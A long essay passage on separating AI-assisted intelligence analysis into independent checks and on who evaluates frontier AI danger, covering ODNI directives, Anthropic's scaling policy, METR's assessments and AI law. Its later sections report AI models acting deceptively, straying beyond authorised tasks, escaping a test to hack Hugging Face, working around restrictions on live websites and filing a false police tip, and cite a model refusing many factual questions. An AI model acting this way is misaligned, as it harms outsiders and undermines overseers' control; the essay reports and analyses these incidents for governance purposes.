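These officers had a lot of practice, as the command posts held 3,850 conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four incidents went on to a conference with more senior people, and none reached the final stage, which would have included the president. But so many harmless alarms can make people careless. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained at the time of "complacency" about false alerts. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers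 would have recognised a real attack if stray data had appeared just before it.

Four air force commands shared the management of the warning equipment, and the two senators wanted one commander to take charge of it. But they thought the people who decide whether an attack is under way should remain separate from those who respond to it. Nobody they asked disagreed, although they conceded that there had been little or no formal study of the question.

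A working satellite would almost certainly detect 1,400 launches, so if it detects none, that is strong evidence that there weren't any. Threat assessment seldom has such good sensors. An AI agent that finds no record of a ship's cargo may have searched a database that doesn't cover the relevant port. In 1973, Aman's listening devices may have picked up nothing unusual because they were switched off for most of the time that mattered.

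### What American rules require

After the intelligence failures over Iraq and the September 2001 attacks, Congress required the director of national intelligence to establish a process for alternative analysis and make a person or office responsible for it. Alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis, re-examines the information and conclusions in intelligence reports. The law, section 1017 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, requires this analysis only "as appropriate", so officials have a lot of discretion over which reports receive it.

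Another section of the act makes someone responsible for ensuring that finished reports are objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources. The Belfer Center (2024), a research institute at Harvard, explains that this requirement led the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to write its standards for analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments.

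Several of its requirements address mistakes the agencies made about Iraq. Analysts should describe how good their sources are, including how old the information is and what might motivate the source. They should keep information separate from their own assumptions and judgments, and explain what would change if an important assumption were wrong. They should also assess plausible alternatives and tell the reader about significant differences between agencies.

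The rules on wording are stricter. "Likely" must mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" 80 to 95 percent. Analysts must not put a confidence level in the same sentence as a probability, because a reader might mistake confidence in the evidence for the chance that the claim is true. For example, they could not write "the cargo is probably centrifuge parts, with moderate confidence".

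An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can go to an ombuds, a senior official who holds no other job in the director's office. Analysts at other agencies normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. The director's office also reviews samples of finished reports and passes on what it learns. These reviews can improve later reports, but they come too late to help when someone is about to board a ship.

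Directive 203 requires analysts to consider other explanations and show disagreements, but one person can do both alone. It does not require a second assessor or separate evidence, and it never mentions AI.

A standard signed in December 2024 sets out how analysts should cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk reports that the standard also covers AI-generated reports and urges agencies to limit the sharing of open-source data that nobody has evaluated. An analyst who followed the standard would tell readers when a chatbot had helped write a report.

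ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the main directive on the subject. It makes staff responsible for any analysis they base on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject a system's output. Agencies must audit their AI systems and, as far as practicable, keep a trail from the input data to the result. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or security prevents it. Where relevant, the software must let analysts follow Directive 203.

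These rules are useful but have gaps. Most of them do not cover a free public chatbot that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. Agencies can waive the minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver within three days. The policy section also doesn't require anyone other than the analyst who used the AI to check its answer before a report goes out.

It is also unclear how much of the directive is still in force. Its minimum practices come from a memorandum that President Joe Biden issued in October 2024. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a new one that speeds up the use of AI and revokes some of Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House says the new memorandum will preserve "clear lines of accountability", as IANS's *Trump signs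 major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reports. The agencies' policies are under review, according to a notice on ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, criticised the revocation of Biden's memorandum in September 2026. They asked inspectors general to investigate the Chinese ship and the Minab strike. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also wrote that strong standards should ensure that no distributed report contains an AI-generated error. No standard can guarantee that, but a rule about who must check what, and before which decisions, would be easier to follow and enforce.

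### The parts of a divided system

The simplest way to divide a fused pipeline is to run its stages as separate AI agents, each with access only to what it needs. One agent searches and saves what it finds, but does not write the conclusion. Another can read the saved material and ask for more, but cannot change what was saved. This keeps an early guess in one agent's working text from influencing every later step. But if both agents use the same model, they will share tendencies from training, so people or different systems need to do some of the work.

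The first part is a fixed record of what the collecting agent gathered. It holds every document the agent opened, with its date, its origin and the search that found it. Later stages can add to the record but not alter it. Each human source has a code number that stays the same across reports, so analysts can see that a hundred reports came from one man without learning his name. A reader can use the record to discover that a chatbot invented an entry in a manifest, or that the word "untested" disappeared from the third draft. The record cannot reveal a lie in an original document or supply evidence that nobody looked for, but it should at least list the searches that found nothing and note whether each database could have held the answer.

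Source validation should go to someone who does not know which conclusion the service favours. In the earlier example, this validator would see the dock worker's employment history, payments and past reports, but not the draft that identifies the cargo as centrifuge parts. The validator would then be less able to go easy on him just because his story fits what everyone expects. This separation would have been useful with Curveball, whose supporters judged him partly by how well his reports matched earlier intelligence.

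A good liar who really did work at the port can still fool a validator working this way. A validator who doesn't know that the case depends on what was inside the crates may also not ask whether the dock worker could see into them. The validator could therefore rate him twice, before and after reading the draft, and keep both ratings on file. If the second rating is higher and the validator has learned nothing new about the man, somebody should ask why. An AI model could compare his story with shift records, but only the collecting agency can send someone to question him.

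Rating the source and the inference separately shows a reader which one is weaker. Suppose one ship's manifest has a 90 percent chance of being accurate, but if it is, the pumps it lists have only a 50 percent chance of being for centrifuges. Another ship's manifest has a 50 percent chance of being accurate, and if it is, the goods it lists have a 90 percent chance of being for centrifuges. Multiplying the two chances gives 45 percent for both ships, but an analyst would need an expert on pumps for the first and someone to look inside the crates for the second. A single rating would hide this difference, as the word "credible" did for Curveball.

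Two ratings do not help if both depend on the same false assumption, such as the belief that only weapons buyers use front companies. The ratings can also look more exact than they are. Nobody has counted how often manifests like this one are accurate, so "90 percent" is an analyst's opinion, and the report should make that clear.

The most expensive part is a second assessor who has independent evidence and answers the same question without seeing the first answer. For the ship, the exporter's invoice would not count as independent evidence, because the exporter also supplied the manifest's details. A customs scan of the crates would, and records of the factory's purchases over the past year might. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that, at equal safety, a rule counting independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, compared with 7.4 percent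 for the best rule counting approving models. The second assessor can catch a forged document or a misreading that affected only the first. But a careful smuggler may deceive both, and the two assessors may share an assumption about who buys such goods.

A service should not require both assessors to agree before it issues a warning. If each recognises 90 percent of real weapons shipments and their errors are independent, both will recognise only 81 percent. Requiring agreement would therefore nearly double the number of shipments that a single assessor would miss. In the missile system, a disagreement between sensors led officers to confer. Disagreement between assessors about a ship should likewise lead to more collection, and the minister should see both assessments if there is no time to resolve it.

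Finally, someone who did not write the question should sign the report. An analyst who asks a chatbot "What nuclear components is this ship carrying?" has assumed that it is carrying some, and may not notice their own assumption. The signatory sees the question beside the answer, opens the original document on which the conclusion most depends, and records having done so. If the signatory reads the material, this check can catch a leading question or a claim that its source does not support, but not a mistake that only a specialist, such as a centrifuge engineer, would recognise. Without that reading, the check achieves nothing.

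The signatory also needs a rule for disagreeing. *Analysis*, the chapter on analysts in the WMD Commission's report, recommended that managers who reject the prevailing view present their own as an alternative, without silencing the specialists. A signatory could do the same, or refuse to sign until someone answers a particular question. A signatory who rewrote the conclusion single-handedly would again have control of the whole judgment.

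### The ship, step by step

In the case Lillis and Cohen reported, one analyst used AI for both the answer and the finished report. In a divided system, the analyst would first ask a neutral question, "What is this ship carrying?" A collecting agent would look for signs of ordinary cargo as well as weapons parts, and save the manifest and the intercepts. An assessing agent would then write a draft that links every claim to a passage in those documents.

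The draft would have a different layout from a finished report and a heading stating that nobody had checked it, for the same reason that NORAD's routine messages no longer look like warnings. The software would block anyone from sending the draft to an operational command.

Three people would then work at the same time. One would check where the manifest and the intercepts came from, without reading the draft. A specialist would receive only the descriptions of the goods and say what the goods might be used for. The second assessor would try to identify the cargo from other evidence, such as customs records or the exporter's past sales. The signatory would compare their answers, read the key passage in the manifest and decide whether to release the report.

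Nobody has published timings for such a workflow. These are rough estimates for an office that has the right people on call:

| Step | Who does it | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Save the originals and link each claim to them | Software, with the analyst checking | 15 minutes |
| Check the sources without seeing the draft | Validator | 1 hour |
| Judge what the goods could be used for | Centrifuge specialist | 1 to 2 hours |
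| Identify the cargo from other evidence | Second assessor | 2 to 6 hours |
| Compare the answers, read the original and sign | Signatory | 45 minutes |

The work would take five to ten hours of staff time, but the delay would be three to seven hours because the three middle steps overlap. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots would cover 45 to 105 nautical miles during that delay. The delay would matter if the ship were about to enter a hostile port, but much less if it had days left at sea.

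The divided system would have had a good chance of catching the real mistake, whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread a genuine entry. An invented entry has no passage to link to, so the first step should expose it. If the manifest listed ordinary industrial pumps, the specialist would probably have said so. A smuggler's false manifest would be harder to catch, because the first three steps might all conclude that the cargo was innocent. Only the second assessor would have much chance of finding the weapons parts, and only if there were a record the smuggler had not controlled.

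When seven hours is too long, the service could skip the second assessor and the source check. Linking the claims, asking a specialist and reading the original would take two to three hours and would still cover both explanations of the chatbot's mistake. The report would have to state which steps were skipped, so that a commander would know the service had only one line of evidence.

### Speed and cost

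Checks are useless if they delay the answer until after the decision. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that American standards don't emphasize usefulness enough, since they list relevance to the decision-maker fifth out of nine. This criticism is slightly unfair to Directive 203, which also makes timeliness one of its five main standards. But an analyst who can produce a draft in a minute will find it hard to tell an impatient commander that the checks will take until evening.

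Checking a second source can be quick, as missile warning shows. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less, yet officers checked the sensors within minutes because the lines to them were already open. For the ship, most of the delay would come from finding the right specialist and getting an answer from the port. A service could shorten that delay by arranging these contacts in advance.

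Commanders can also prepare while others check. In June 1980, the bomber crews started their engines but did not take off, which Hart and Goldwater called prudent. A navy could move a boarding team closer and wait for the signature. Such precautions carry some risk, since China might react to warships approaching its vessel, but the navy can turn back more easily before anyone has boarded.

Staffing would be a bigger obstacle if every AI output needed the full process. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. At five hours each, 5,000 targets would need 25,000 hours of work a day, or more than 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. That is more people than the 2,000-person targeting cell such software was supposed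 to replace.

A service could instead apply the parts that take little effort to every report. Software can keep the record and link the claims, and an analyst can give two ratings almost as quickly as one. The validator, the specialist and the second assessor would work only on reports that might lead to the use of force or some other serious step. Every other report would keep its "unchecked" label, and the service would have to complete the remaining checks before anyone based an operation on it. This would also protect against false reports that do no harm for years until somebody relies on them.

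Even a limited system needs staff, and governments do not always provide them. The Pentagon set up an office in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). If a divided system had the same shortage, one officer might end up as validator, second assessor and signatory, and the roles would no longer be separate in practice.

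### Will people approve whatever they see?

A more basic objection is that a human signature adds nothing, because people who see a long series of confident reports will approve them all. When people approve reports this way, their signatures mainly determine who gets blamed. The officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets is a strong example of this kind of approval.

The officers of June 1980, by contrast, decided within minutes that the nuclear attack shown on their screens wasn't real. They had a second display to compare with the first, knew what a real attack should look like, and expected false alarms. The officer reviewing Lavender's targets apparently had a name, a score and very little time. People reject a false report more readily when they have something to compare it with and know that rejecting it is a normal part of the job.

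A service can give its signatories some of these advantages. It could have them read the key documents and write down their own estimate before the software shows them the draft's conclusion, so that they can't approve the draft with just a click. Limiting how many reports one person may sign in a day would also help.

It should also measure whether signatories catch false reports. If only five reports in 1,000 are false, a signatory who approves everything will still be right 99.5 percent of the time. Managers could mix in 50 false reports they have written and count how many each signatory rejects. A signatory's review is useful if they reject 40 of them, but not if they reject only two. This test would also show whether a signatory gets worse towards the end of a shift.

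Planted reports are dangerous if they escape, as the simulated attack of November 1979 did. NORAD then built a separate test centre with no electrical connection to its main complex. An intelligence service could not separate its tests as completely, because signatories can only be tested fairly within their normal work. It would need software that blocks every planted report from leaving the office, whatever the signatory decides. If the tests show that signatories approve false reports about as often as true ones, requiring their signature delays every warning and catches almost no mistakes. The service should then give signatories more time and better evidence, or abolish the requirement.

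## Who should judge how dangerous an AI system is?

In the divided system for the ship, one person writes a report and another signs it. AI companies rarely have that separation when they assess their own products. The developer's own staff fill all three roles, and then its managers, who are under commercial pressure to release the model, decide whether to do so. Outsiders have begun to check parts of this process, and the best-documented case is Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

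### One company's process

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and can revise it. The policy sets thresholds at which the company promises to take further steps. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because a model that helps build its successor could leave people little time to notice a problem. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets this threshold once it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

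The company collects most of the information itself. Its staff score models on benchmarks, track training runs and ask colleagues how much AI helps them. They then write a Risk Report, which combines analysis and assessment. The second report covered February to July 2026, ran to 186 pages and rated four kinds of danger. The 2024 version of the policy left the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of the company's founders.

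Honest people can still make mistakes under this arrangement. The February report relied partly on a survey of how people used the company's model. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. The report's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

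By August the evidence was weaker in one respect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic's best tests of research ability had "saturated", meaning models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and therefore changed an old risk rating it had made before noticing the gap.

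In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers can't check this when a company writes the report on itself.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They were the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what they saw, which included data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they also learned when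 each unreleased model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually measure progress from public launches, so they miss models already in use inside the company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of benchmark results, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4.

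METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. Even a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may wait days for a computer to run it.

On the same day, METR published its review of the August Risk Report. Anthropic had written publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. News outlets repeated this claim, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of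 the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but a reader could take it to mean 1.3, and the doubt that Anthropic left out concerned the number in its policy. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so whoever words the conclusion can in effect decide whether the company has met its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

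In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have hastened that admission, though the earlier filing shows that the company was already close to making it.

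### Access, conclusions and publication

Anthropic gave METR more data than METR had expected and let it control its own methods and conclusions. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which findings depended on it. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, which a reader would need to judge how far the acceleration could go.

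An outside assessor can therefore be free in one respect and restricted in another, as METR's work in 2026 shows:

| Assessment | Access to evidence | Freedom to conclude | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, spring | Internal models and non-public evidence | The companies had no editorial control | The companies approved what evidence METR could disclose, and withheld little that mattered |
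| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus ten working days of testing | METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text | A summary, which Anthropic included in its own document about the model |
| Acceleration of research, August to October | Extensive internal data and interviews | METR decided | METR published its main conclusions but not most of the best evidence |

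The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and METR's announcement of it. The second comes from a note on independence that METR (2026) attached to its summary. METR was unusually candid in this note, since few readers would otherwise guess that the company being assessed could edit the text.

The word "independent" can also hide limits on access. For the acceleration study, METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with its staff. Anthropic could decline particular requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore made its own judgment but depended on Anthropic for most of the collection. The same was true of METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which METR admitted that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game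 them. Evaluators have good reason to want the records a company keeps for its own use, because those are harder to slant than answers to an evaluator's questions.

Anthropic argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious argument, because a report warning of dangerous acceleration would partly defeat its purpose if rivals could learn from it how to accelerate. The argument is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. METR did not endorse it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

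On 27 November, a committee of British MPs asked for METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that the case against publishing the report did not rule out sharing it confidentially, and asked for a private copy by 11 December.

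Byrne's distinction is a good one. Anthropic could show the missing evidence to a second evaluator, or to the British government institute that already tests its models, since neither sells a competing product. If that reviewer disagreed with METR, the public could learn of the disagreement without seeing the secret evidence. MI6 refused even such limited sharing in 2002, when it kept its new source's report from the defence ministry's experts.

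### When companies restrained themselves

A company's own evaluators can sometimes stop it from releasing a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

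This is better evidence than a written promise, because OpenAI gave up a launch while racing its competitors. But OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason for caution. That July, several of its agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from the MP Chi Onwurah to the minister for AI, asks whether voluntary commitments are still enough after that incident. Another model that strayed beyond its task could have driven away customers as well as endangered the public. A fault that customers would never notice would be a harder test of the company's judgment.

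Anthropic provided a different kind of counter-evidence on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

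No outsider had forced Anthropic to publish the whole list, but at least one victim criticized how it had handled the matter. In July a small Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police had marked it as spam. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

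An outside event had also prompted Anthropic's earlier review of its cyber evaluations. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the review began only after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found transcripts suggesting that its own models might have reached the internet, and halted all cyber evaluations the same day. A rule requiring every developer to report such incidents would give other developers more reasons to review their own evaluations.

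### Rivals, governments and private evaluators

In a pilot alignment evaluation exercise in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

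A rival has much of the expertise that outsiders lack and no reason to flatter. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 model to be at least as well behaved as its own models overall, so its results were not simply self-serving. But each company had designed its tests around its own models, which made direct comparisons unfair. Rivals may also agree to go easy on each other because each can embarrass the other. The exercise covered models already on sale, so it could not affect the decision to release them, and few companies would hand an unreleased model and its training records to their main competitor.

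Governments can more easily keep companies' secrets from competitors. *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister's written answer of 3 December, confirms that Britain's AI Security Institute still tests the most capable models before release. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it had a different name. Both bodies depend largely on the companies' cooperation.

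A government may also want the industry to succeed. Britain courts AI investment, and the American military used Claude in the Iran war, so the state can be both customer and judge. People also move between government and industry. In her letter, Onwurah complains of a "clear conflict of interest" because Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency.

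Private evaluators are more varied. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would receive access like that of employees. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with desks and equipment at the company. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second evaluator must be able to repeat a test to discover that the first made a mistake.

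### Who pays, and who chooses the tests?

Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Accenture is a harder case because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it has more to lose than METR by publishing something Anthropic dislikes.

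Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, firmly concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from the work. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

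Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's later work addresses part of the objection. METR had already rejected the reasoning of one Anthropic report in May, and in November it found that another had understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Unlike Team B's conclusion, METR's therefore could not have been predicted from the choice of assessors, which made it more informative. The objection about authority still stands, because METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic change a rating or delay a model.

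The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of evaluator. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. An evaluator who mostly reads the developer's scores can only find mistakes in how the developer interpreted them. To look for a danger that the developer has not considered, the evaluator needs to pick the questions. METR's reliance on information from Anthropic falls well short of George's condition for a fair debate, that neither side should have much more information than the other.

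Evaluators and developers may also use the same tools. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic examined OpenAI's models largely with an auditing agent built on Claude. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data. AI models tend to make similar mistakes and to favour answers like their own, so a fault in Claude could affect both the test and the model being tested. An evaluator could reduce this risk by repeating the important steps with another company's model and having people read a sample of the raw transcripts.

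The human assessors also overlap to some extent. METR's website lists a partnership with the British institute, membership of an American government consortium and technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR's advice probably improves the work of all three. But if METR tends to miss some kind of danger, the other three may miss it too, so approval from all four may not amount to four independent opinions.

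In-depth assessment also takes time. METR published its finding about the models of 15 July on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If progress had doubled in speed, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks would have before. The assessment before the release of Mythos 5.1 allowed only ten working days for testing, but its findings were ready when the model came out. Permanent staff inside the company could complete in-depth assessments sooner, since they would already know the data when a new model appeared. But they might also come to share their hosts' views, a long-standing risk of putting analysts beside case officers.

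### What the law requires

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, also commits signatories to using outside evaluators. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

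California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes how far they used outside evaluators, though it does not require them to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The state can fine developers that break these rules, but the law does not let it block a release.

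The federal government has no comparable statute. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes legislation as largely stalled, although this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. Companies have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

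These arrangements are voluntary, but the federal government has shown that it can stop a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence the government considers or what standard a model has to meet.

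Britain tests AI models, but no law requires companies to submit them. In September, UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions for the companies, including whether they should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. A company that decides this makes the first assessment itself, before any outsider sees the evidence.

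### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to take some of these decisions away from companies like his own. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

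David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that come to serve the companies they were meant to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related doubt about Amodei's September essay. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

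In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before. His motives are hard to test, but the effects of each proposal are easier to consider. Testing and embedded evaluators cost a small developer a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic, so requiring them could protect the leading companies unless the law covers only the most powerful models. The waiting period would most disadvantage a company whose models already do much of its research, as METR's findings suggest Anthropic's do. But a rule that delays every company equally also preserves the leader's advantage.

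Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei argues for legislation because one company's restraint has little effect on the pace of the whole industry.

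In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor or decide which findings the supervisor may send to the government. But Anthropic can end METR's access, and it decides how much of METR's evidence Parliament can read. A law that gave officials the power to block training would also need to give them the underlying records and people able to interpret them. Otherwise officials would have to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model is.
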